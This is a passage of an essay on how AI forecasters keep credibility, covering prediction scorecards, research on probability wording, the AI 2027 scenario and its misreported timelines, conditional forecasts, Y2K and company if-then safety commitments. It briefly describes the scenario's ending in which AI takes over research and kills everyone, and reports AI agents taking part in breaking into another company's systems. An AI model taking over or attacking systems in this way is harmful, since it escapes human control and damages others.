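Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her score could depend heavily on the last verdict. AI had solved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told her that it couldn't yet explain its work well enough to write the paper. If all five of the easier tasks succeed by December and the other four hard ones fail, her average Brier score will be 0.04 if the paper counts as a failure and 0.10 if it counts as a success. She leaned towards counting it as a success, even though the higher score would make her forecast look worse. That is reassuring, but the verdict also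 fits her wider warning that AI is moving fast and the world is unprepared, so it wasn't entirely against her interests.

Checking early also makes progress look faster than it is, because in August a task could already count as done but could not yet count as failed. Cotra also had two AI models do much of the grading. One at first marked the four-minute film as done, but when she asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

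Brooks has kept his scorecard for longer. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he says the predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He also says he nearly predicted in 2018 that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. Knowing that he would have to grade himself may have helped him decide.

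Brooks's record looks better partly because he usually predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark both as "not wrong". He gives himself mixed marks on large language models. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but he says he had no idea what it would be.

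Brooks has also added a category called "hemming and hawing", for developments that resemble what he said would take much longer but don't quite match what people had promised. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi service would let people choose where to get in and out in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's customers in San Francisco can already do this, but Brooks doesn't count his prediction as a failure because Waymo's staff can give the cars instructions remotely when they get stuck. The distinction is reasonable, but many passengers would say the prediction had failed. He is stricter with his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big US cities before 2028. He now lets services with remote help count towards the 50, which makes it easier to prove him wrong.

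In summer 2026 Brooks graded seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, nearly all as correct. Most of them look safe. For example, he had said that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. But he says events have guaranteed that his two space travel predictions will be correct, then admits that his date for weekly tourist flights was too optimistic. An outside grader would probably have split that prediction into one success and one failure.

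The State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions a year, each with a one-year deadline, and grades them in the next edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Its predictions did best on what companies and their products would do (75% with half credit, for predictions up to 2024) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each, though from only four predictions apiece). Readers can use this record to decide which of the report's current forecasts to take seriously, which they couldn't do from a single famous success or failure.

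The forecasters say that many of their misses were too early rather than wrong about the direction, but they still count these as misses, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". They also never change a prediction's original wording, and they give a reason for each verdict. The partial hits deserve more suspicion, as the forecasters acknowledge. Only 8 of the first 59 predictions got that grade, but 5 of the 10 from 2025 did. Just two of those ten were full hits, so the year scores 20% on a strict count and 45% with half credit. The predictions may have become more detailed, with more ways to be half right, or the grading may have become more lenient.

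The report gives no probabilities, so even perfect grading couldn't show whether its predictions are well calibrated. A 48% success rate is excellent for events that each had a one in five chance, and poor for events that were nearly certain. Comparing that figure with Brooks's record also makes no sense, because he mostly predicts that things won't happen soon, while the report's predictions are deliberately about unusual events.

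Nobody has measured whether a public scorecard makes people trust a forecaster more. The experiment by Ebersole and colleagues suggests that it might, since publishing one's own failure raised both ratings. A week after Brooks published his January scorecard, Hiltzik wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that people should be thankful for him (*A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, 2026), though Hiltzik was already complaining about hype. Forecasters who expect to do badly are also less likely to keep a scorecard, so those who keep one are probably better than average to begin with. Readers who don't trust the verdicts can grade the predictions themselves, because the original wording of those by Brooks, Cotra and the State of AI Report is still online.

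## Ranges and probabilities

Forecasters can also try to protect their credibility in advance, by saying how unsure they are. There are four common ways to do it:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Range of dates | "I'm 80% sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2040" |
| Range of probabilities | "There is a 10% to 30% chance of AGI by 2028" |
| Single probability | "There is a 20% chance of AGI by 2028" |
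| Words | "AGI is unlikely by 2028" |

A range of dates describes when an event might happen, while a range of probabilities means that the forecaster can't say exactly how likely it is. Arguments about AI timelines are mostly about dates. Psychologists have mostly tested forecasts expressed in words or probabilities, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

### When an "unlikely" event happens

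Jenkins and colleagues ran three experiments on this problem. In the first, 291 people read online about an erupting volcano. One group read a volcanologist's forecast that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, and another read that there was a "20% likelihood" of this. Two more groups read both, one with the word first and the other with the number first. Participants rated the volcanologist's credibility before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

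Credibility fell in all four groups, most for "unlikely" and least for "20% likelihood" alone. The wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far credibility fell and about 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast was. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" still did significantly worse than the number alone.

People seem to hear "unlikely" as "it won't happen". In related experiments, participants looked at a chart of possible flood distances and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance longer than any on the chart. If the flood then goes that far, the forecaster looks wrong. People who hear "20%" instead aren't led to focus on the event not happening, so they are less surprised when it does.

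The second experiment, with 243 people, used flood and forest fire scenarios and added a range of "10–30% likelihood". Forecasters who used the word again lost the most credibility, and those who used the range or the single figure did equally well. The third, with 246 people, compared 20% with a wide range (10–30%) and a narrow one (15–25%). Forecasters who used the narrow range seemed to lose a little less credibility, but the difference was not significant. With only about 80 people per wording, the experiment could have missed a small advantage.

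Jenkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did find an advantage for ranges, in which Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) told participants about the risk of a terrorist attack. When the outcome went against the forecast, participants found forecasters more credible and blamed them less if they had given a range instead of a single percentage. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the benefits and drawbacks of a range cancelled out in their own experiments. A range can look honest because it admits uncertainty, but in some studies it also made people doubt the forecaster's competence. Alternatively, people given "10–30%" may simply think of 20%.

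Lower credibility also did not make people ignore the danger. In the volcano experiment, participants imagined the same volcanologist giving the same forecast two years later. Whichever wording they had read, they leaned slightly more towards evacuating a nearby city than they had the first time. After the flood or fire, participants were willing to pay more for insurance, which makes sense because the forecaster had made the danger sound too remote.

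The closest match in AI is someone who calls an advance unlikely shortly before it happens. Many of the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold would probably have looked worse if they had written "very unlikely". A failed warning is the reverse case, in which something the speaker called likely does not happen. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, a 2017 study by the same researchers, also included that case and found that numbers were no better than words.

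### When words do better than numbers

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested whether people simply prefer numbers. They asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". The participants then learned that they had followed the forecast, and whether it had made them richer or poorer. They rated the adviser only afterwards, because Collins and Mandel doubted that anyone could sensibly judge credibility from a single sentence.

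| Forecast | What happened | More credible wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or 20% | The stock rose | The number, by 0.96 standard deviations |
| "Unlikely" or 20% | The stock fell | The word, by 0.80 standard deviations |
| "Likely" or 70% | The stock rose | No clear difference |
| "Likely" or 70% | The stock fell | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel think the words also work as advice. An adviser who calls a rise unlikely seems to be telling the client not to buy, and gets the credit or blame for that advice. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous, and could sound like a reason to buy if most stocks have a lower chance of rising. A second, larger experiment supported this explanation. Participants thought the words made the adviser's recommendation clearer, while the numbers made the probability clearer.

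These results mean that a number isn't always the better choice for someone who only wants to be believed. Suppose that an adviser is well calibrated and makes five forecasts of 20%. On average the event happens once, and on that occasion the number is better by 0.96. On the other four the word is better by 0.80. Over all five forecasts the word comes out ahead by an average of

(4 × 0.80 − 0.96) / 5 ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

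This assumes that people judge forecasts separately and weigh them equally. They probably don't if the fifth event is a disaster, since one missed catastrophe is likely to count for more than four correct reassurances. But the reasoning may help explain why so many experts express probabilities in words. Jenkins and colleagues also cite a 1990 study in which people preferred to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words.

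Collins and Mandel's most useful advice for warnings about AI is to keep the forecast separate from the recommendation. A researcher who says a takeover is "unlikely this decade" may mean a 10% chance, which many people would consider a good reason for strict precautions, but a listener could easily take it as advice to do nothing. The researcher could instead say "10%" and then argue for the precautions.

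### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust at the start?

Jenkins and colleagues found little sign that giving a range or a probability makes forecasters look as if they don't know their subject. Before participants learned what had happened, the wording had no reliable effect on credibility in any of the three experiments.

Larger studies mostly agree. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, and some were also told how uncertain the figures were. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. But these were facts about the present, and readers may expect less certainty about the future.

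In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested how people judge advisers who give uncertain forecasts, in 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants rated advisers lower when they sounded unsure of themselves, but did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice admitted uncertainty. This fits the earlier finding that people prefer confident advisers until they learn that the confidence was unjustified, since a forecaster can say "there is a 20% chance" confidently.

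Stating a probability can also protect trust over a series of forecasts. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc used a game in which students decided each night whether to salt the roads. Students who saw the chance of freezing as well as a predicted temperature trusted the forecasts more, and made better decisions, than those who saw only the temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, students who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and the effect was weaker among those who also saw a probability. This is encouraging for forecasters who expect to be wrong sometimes, but it may not apply to forecasts about AGI, because the students got a result every night and people who hear an AGI forecast may wait ten years for one.

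Audiences tend to prefer narrow ranges. In studies that Jenkins and colleagues review, people thought forecasters who gave narrow ranges were more competent and trustworthy, and trusted precise forecasts more even when they were less likely to contain the true answer. Forecasters therefore have a reason to give a narrower range than they believe, because it will look better until the result falls outside it.

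### Median and mode

A forecaster who wants to give one date instead of a range still has to decide which date. Suppose that someone believes the following about AGI at the end of 2025:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 11% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | – |

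The mode, or most likely year, is 2027 if no later year has more than an 18% chance. The median, the date by which there is a 50% chance, falls in 2029. The mode is earlier because almost half of the probability is spread thinly over the many years after 2029. This is common in technology forecasts because a project can be delayed by decades but can't finish that far ahead of schedule.

All of these statements describe the same belief. "AGI will most likely arrive in 2027" sounds like a confident prediction, but the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that it will arrive in another year and a 72% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2027.

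The median can also move without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose that the remaining 47% is spread evenly at 5% a year from 2030, and that 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI. The forecaster then divides the chances for later years by 0.72 so that they add up to 100% again, which moves the median from September 2029 to early 2032. A journalist could report that the forecaster had pushed AGI back by two and a half years, when the forecaster had only ruled out two years that had never been likely.

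### What the authors of *AI 2027* believed

*AI 2027* is the best-known case of readers mistaking a most likely outcome for a firm forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, published the scenario in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on AI forecasting at OpenAI. He was already known for a 2021 essay predicting the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. His co-authors included Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, a superforecaster.

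In the scenario, AI agents learn to do all of a leading company's programming in early 2027. They then take over its research and build ever more capable successors, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

*AI 2027*'s authors did not think its scenario was more likely than not to happen on schedule. They wrote in a footnote on the front page that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later, and that the scenario "depicts something like our mode". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates two of them have given since 2018. They use "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

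| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(The 2018 figure is a guess based on Kokotajlo's statement at the time that there was a 30% chance by 2040.)

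In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. A co-author has since said it was too late to rewrite the whole story to happen a year later, so they published it unchanged.

Lifland also describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. Adding detail to a story gives people something specific to think about and check, but makes the story less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Parts of a detailed scenario are therefore likely to be wrong even if its general direction is right.

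The scenario reached an unusually large audience for a forecast by a small non-profit. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The columnist Ross Douthat, introducing his interview with Kokotajlo on the *New York Times* podcast Interesting Times, said the forecast suggested "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. He kept the "may" but gave no other date in the introduction.

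### The January headlines

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new mathematical model of AI progress, which generally gave later dates. A week later eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that a "leading AI doomsayer" was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end. The *Guardian* ran a similar story, which the *Irish Examiner* reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story began by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

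Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario was published and later moved to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Anyone who knew only the scenario's title would have concluded that he had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2034, a delay of seven years. But 2027 was roughly the authors' mode, and the 2034 figure came from the project's website, which at the time showed the model's results with Lifland's estimates by default. Lifland expected slower progress.

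The journalists had grounds for reporting a change, because Kokotajlo had written on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The Irish Examiner article also reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected it to take longer. A careful reader could have learned from the article that the headline was too simple, but not that the two dates came from different people.

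The authors published their correction on 27 January. They wrote that they had never been confident of 2027 and still thought AGI might come soon. They accepted some of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or new mode. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

The mistake continued to appear after it had been corrected. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported in October that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January, although his actual forecast had by then moved earlier. Even sympathetic writers got details wrong. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a mostly friendly discussion, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that events since AI 2027's publication had led Kokotajlo to move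 his median to 2028, but Kokotajlo had made that change two months before publication.

### Grading the scenario, and moving the dates back

In February 2026 AI Futures Project compared its scenario for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantitative measures, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

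| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The prediction for the programming score was far off. The best score when they published was 72%, so the score had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The 65% figure also depends on how the authors combined their results. They averaged within each kind of measure first, so that the seven predictions about computing power did not dominate the total. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%. The grade is easier to trust because they chose the method that made their scenario look worse.

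Readers can also use a pace to update the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI takes over programming about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, until the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which arrives after 33 months in the scenario, would take about 51 months, until mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved these dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

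This calculation assumes that AI progress is following the scenario's path at a lower speed. If AI stops improving at some unforeseen point, adjusting the speed will not give the right date. The early part of the scenario was also the easiest to get right, because it mostly continued existing trends. Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore only weak evidence for the superintelligence in the later chapters.

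Soon afterwards the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

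Their main evidence was the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of programming tasks, in time taken by a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, so at four months each this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Another expert could reasonably have left the requirement at three years.

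In August the authors estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's and moved their dates slightly earlier again. They also began to assume in their forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically possible. The August medians are therefore not quite comparable with the previous ones, some of which allowed for delays such as government action.

On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee about AI companies' efforts to automate their own research. He told the senators that it was unclear when the companies would succeed, but that his team thought it could happen any year now. He then gave his own forecast: "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026).

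The invitation shows that Kokotajlo kept his access to Congress after the January headlines, but it is weaker evidence that senators believed his dates. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the hearing centred on an incident in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Senators could worry about that without accepting any forecast. The doubts Liu describes about slowing AI down concerned competition with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa.

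### Was the title a mistake?

Critics say the authors brought the January headlines on themselves, because most people who hear of a forecast called *AI 2027* will never open it and will assume its authors expect something decisive in 2027, which a footnote can't correct. The lead author already thought 2028 was the better guess, and Lifland thought 2031, so neither would have given the year in the title as a median. Some critics who share the authors' concerns also fear that if 2028 arrives without superintelligence, people will treat everyone who warned about AI as a crackpot.

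The authors partly accepted this concern. One called it very reasonable and said they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer at the start or taken the time to move the story to a later year. They considered renaming the scenario but thought this would have large drawbacks and only repeat what they had been saying all along. They also planned a second big scenario set around 2032, closer to Lifland's median, so that readers would see more than one date.

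Some of the arguments for the title are weak. The authors chose it with a survey, and one of them had preferred "What 2027 Looks Like", but that name contains the same year. A sympathetic commentator argued that nobody will mind the title if AI is obviously changing the world by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it isn't. The first claim is probably right, but the second is weak because a scenario with two years left is very different from one whose date has passed. In April 2026, the median AGI forecast of Kokotajlo, one of the authors, was about mid-2029, so "AI 2029" would have been close to his best guess.

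Their best defence is that a specific year made people pay attention. Nobody knows whether Vance would have read a paper with a range such as 2026 to 2045 in its title. Specific dates also let them grade their own predictions, which they couldn't have done with a vague story. But dates in the text would have been enough for grading, so this is a better defence of the dates in the scenario than of the year in the title.

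The group used a year in a title again in July 2026, for *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios describes the essay as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power more widely, so the year is not a forecast. Someone who sees only the two titles could easily think that the group has moved its prediction back by 13 years.

Nobody has measured how much the episode hurt the authors' credibility. A survey could compare how much people who saw the January headlines and similar people who didn't trust Kokotajlo's next forecast. For now, critics have something easy to quote, and the scenario's deadline has not passed. If 2027 ends without automated research, the same headlines will probably return, with more justification. The authors' medians will still be on record, but those medians did not prevent the mistake in January.

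### How wide a range should be

A forecaster could avoid most of these problems by giving a range so wide that it is almost sure to be right. Statisticians have a scoring rule that discourages this. For a range that the forecaster is 80% sure of, the score is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Here both are in years, and lower is better. The factor of 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20% chance of being outside the range. With this factor, as with the Brier score, honesty is the best policy. Three forecasters might score as follows:

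| 80% range for AGI | Score if it arrives in 2030 | Score if it arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2030 | 2 | 52 |
| 2027 to 2037 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 to 2100 | 73 | 73 |

The narrow range does best if AGI arrives in 2030 and very badly if it is five years late. The widest range includes the arrival date in both cases, but it scores worst in both because it is so wide. Minsky's "between four and four hundred years" would score at least 396.

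Audiences don't use this rule. They tend to prefer narrow ranges when a prediction is made, and later many will notice only whether the result fell inside. The widest range that still sounds expert is therefore probably the safest for a speaker who cares only about reputation. But a range like "2027 to 2100" gives little help to a government deciding whether to pass a law this year. It leaves out how likely the event is in the next few years, so two people could both give that range and disagree completely about 2028.

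A probability for a nearby date is often more useful. The imaginary forecaster with a median of 2029 could say "there is a 28% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and about a 50% chance by late 2029". An official can compare the 28% with the cost of preparing. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster can fairly reply that the forecast gave that outcome a 72% chance, which someone who said only "2027" could not do. The evidence from volcanoes and stocks suggests that many listeners will still hold it against the forecaster a little, and that the number won't help for likely events.

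Short statements also lose less meaning when people repeat them. A journalist who wants to quote *AI 2027* accurately has to explain what a mode is, who gave each median, and which milestone each date refers to. Kokotajlo's sentence to the Senate gives odds and a deadline, and all of it fits in a headline. An editor can still reduce it to "AI expert says 2028", much as Christiano's estimate of even odds became a headline about AI probably killing most people. Even the shortened Kokotajlo headline would be less misleading than the January stories, because 2028 was the date by which he thought the chances were even.

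## Conditional predictions

A conditional prediction has the form "if A, then B by date D". In the probabilistic version, the forecaster gives a chance of B that applies only if A holds.

Suppose someone says, "If the US government takes over the AI companies by the end of 2027, AGI will arrive by the end of 2029." There are four possible outcomes:

| Takeover by 2027 (A) | AGI by 2029 (B) | What this shows about the claim |
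|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It was right |
| Yes | No | It was wrong |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| No | No | Nothing |

Only the two rows with a takeover test the claim. The same would be true if the speaker had said "a 90% chance of AGI" instead of "AGI will arrive". A speaker can therefore avoid being proved wrong by choosing a condition that never holds. If a takeover is 5% likely, there is a 95% chance that nobody will ever be able to refute the claim. Listeners may also think the claim is stronger than it is. A 90% chance of AGI after a takeover that is 5% likely adds only 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% to the overall chance of AGI.

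Most public conditional predictions about AI are about what will happen if a trend continues or if nobody prevents a harm. Companies also promise to take precautions if their AI reaches a stated level of ability.

### If the trend continues

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the future of AI. Its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He used "AGI" to mean AI that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

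Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Better algorithms added another half, so "effective" computing power grew about tenfold a year. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is 4.8 years, which gives

10^4.8 ≈ 63,000

This is close to his best guess of 100,000. GPT-2 and GPT-4 were separated by an increase of about that size, and he compared the difference between them to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argued that another such increase should take AI from high-school student to expert. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his word for fixes that let a model use more of its ability, such as giving it tools or time to work through a problem.

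The forecast about AGI is much less certain than the trends. Researchers can measure computing power, but they have no scale for checking that the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student equals the gap between that student and a research engineer. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that companies could run out of training data, that unhobbling could achieve less than he hoped, or that the trends could break. He wrote that "the error bars are large", but also that "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and he gave no probability for either the conditions or the result.

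Several people graded the essay about two years later. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard written partly with AI, rated three predictions as on track, including the growth in effective computing power and in investment. Edison rated the prediction that freely available models would fade as wrong, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models, and left "AGI by 2027" open. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed and eight others as false, including a voluntary merger of the AI labs and a coalition of democracies. Some of those verdicts may be too early, because Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in only around 2027 or 2028.

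A prediction's grade can also go out of date quickly. For *How did Leo do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's claims in March. The clearest miss was revenue, which was predicted to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 but had reached at most $60 billion by then. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion between them, so whether the prediction failed now depends on whether the two companies are counted together.

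The good grades for the trends make the AGI forecast easier to test, though they don't show that it is right. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at this pace until the end of 2027, and AI still can't do an AI researcher's job, Aschenbrenner can't say that the trend stopped. He could still blame unhobbling. A condition protects the forecaster from any result if people can check it only by looking at the outcome. Unhobbling comes close to this, because nobody has a good independent measure of it and the main sign that it had fallen short would be that AGI hadn't arrived.

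### If nobody acts

Most warnings have the unstated condition that nobody prevents the harm. If people listen and prevent it, the warning can look like a false alarm.

Suppose someone warns of a 40% chance of disaster without precautions and 5% with them, while a sceptic says 1% either way. If people take precautions and nothing happens, that result is only 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04 times as likely on the sceptic's view, so it is almost no evidence for either view. If they take no precautions and nothing happens, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.60 ≈ 1.65. Even when most people heeded a warning, the best evidence about it therefore comes from cases where people took no precautions.

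The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the most famous case. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The Irish Times' *Few symptoms of doom but it's too early for the all-clear* reports that the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni had predicted a recession as bad as the one in 1974, and that the analyst firm Giga had predicted legal costs of more than $1 trillion. Companies and governments spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. On 1 January 2000 there were only minor problems.

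Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries did little or nothing. A British business group told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Failures had been predicted if systems were not fixed, and those countries came much closer to meeting that condition, but the failures still didn't happen. Most of America's 23 million small businesses also avoided them, although many were not ready.

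Defenders of the repairs have several replies:

- Italy did more than people think. The £1.6 million it supposedly spent was only the running cost of its co-ordinating body, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, which cites the consultancy GartnerGroup.
- Some countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries, but not for Italy.
- Late starters could copy other countries' solutions. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't do the same, though somebody had to find the solutions first.
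- Many failures went unnoticed. In US surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. Quiggin takes this as a sign that most firms could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares Y2K spending to fire insurance and thinks firms that did nothing were lucky. Luck could explain why a single firm avoided trouble, but it hardly explains why whole countries did. In a press report reprinted by the Cult Education Institute, Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley in an international banking group on Y2K, said the question of how late starters had managed so well was "plaguing all of us".

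Both sides had reputations to protect. Quiggin had written sceptical columns before 2000. Thomas (2017), who argues in a lecture that the repairs prevented much worse problems, had led Deloitte's international Y2K business. The repairs probably prevented serious trouble in some critical systems, which even Italy worked on, but it is much harder to believe that most of the other spending was necessary.

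Managers who ordered Y2K repairs risked little. If nothing went wrong, they could credit the repairs, whereas a manager who had refused would have taken the blame for any failure. But Quiggin cites a survey in which 63% of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers called Y2K mostly hype. More than 100 of 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K in October 2003 referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom in equipment spending. Neither figure measures whether people paid less attention to the next warning.

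People who warn about AI could make their warnings easier to test by predicting what will happen where nobody acts on them. For example, someone who wants AI companies to block help with cyberattacks could predict how much more often attackers will use the models of companies that don't. A warning about human extinction would be harder to test this way because everyone would share the same outcome, leaving no separate group to compare.

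### If AI reaches a threshold

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. People with very different timelines can support the same commitment because it requires the safeguards once a model has the capability and little more than testing until then.

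Breaking a promise should damage trust in a company's honesty more than a wrong forecast would, because the company can decide whether to keep its promise, while a forecaster usually can't control whether a prediction comes true.

Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give someone with no specialist training a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model would have to stop even determined users from getting that advice, and make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model. Nobody can test for this capability directly, because that would mean letting people build the weapon. Companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them probably lacks the capability, but one that does well may still be little help in a real laboratory.

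By 2024 three leading companies had policies of this sort. OpenAI's policy barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy listed thresholds and safeguards, but let the company decide case by case which safeguards a threshold required. Anthropic said in its policy that it would pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind. METR, which helped shape the idea, warned from the beginning, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

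Anthropic acted on one of its thresholds in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for its model Claude Opus 4. NBC DFW reported that the company had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for accepting the extra burden when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear.

Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are out before such studies end. On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now lists safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. It also justified the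 change on the grounds that governments had done little and that a single company might find the safeguards for more dangerous models impossible to achieve.

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) also admits that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have forced a pause and could have badly hurt the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He also thought that if one company paused alone, most people would see it as crying wolf.

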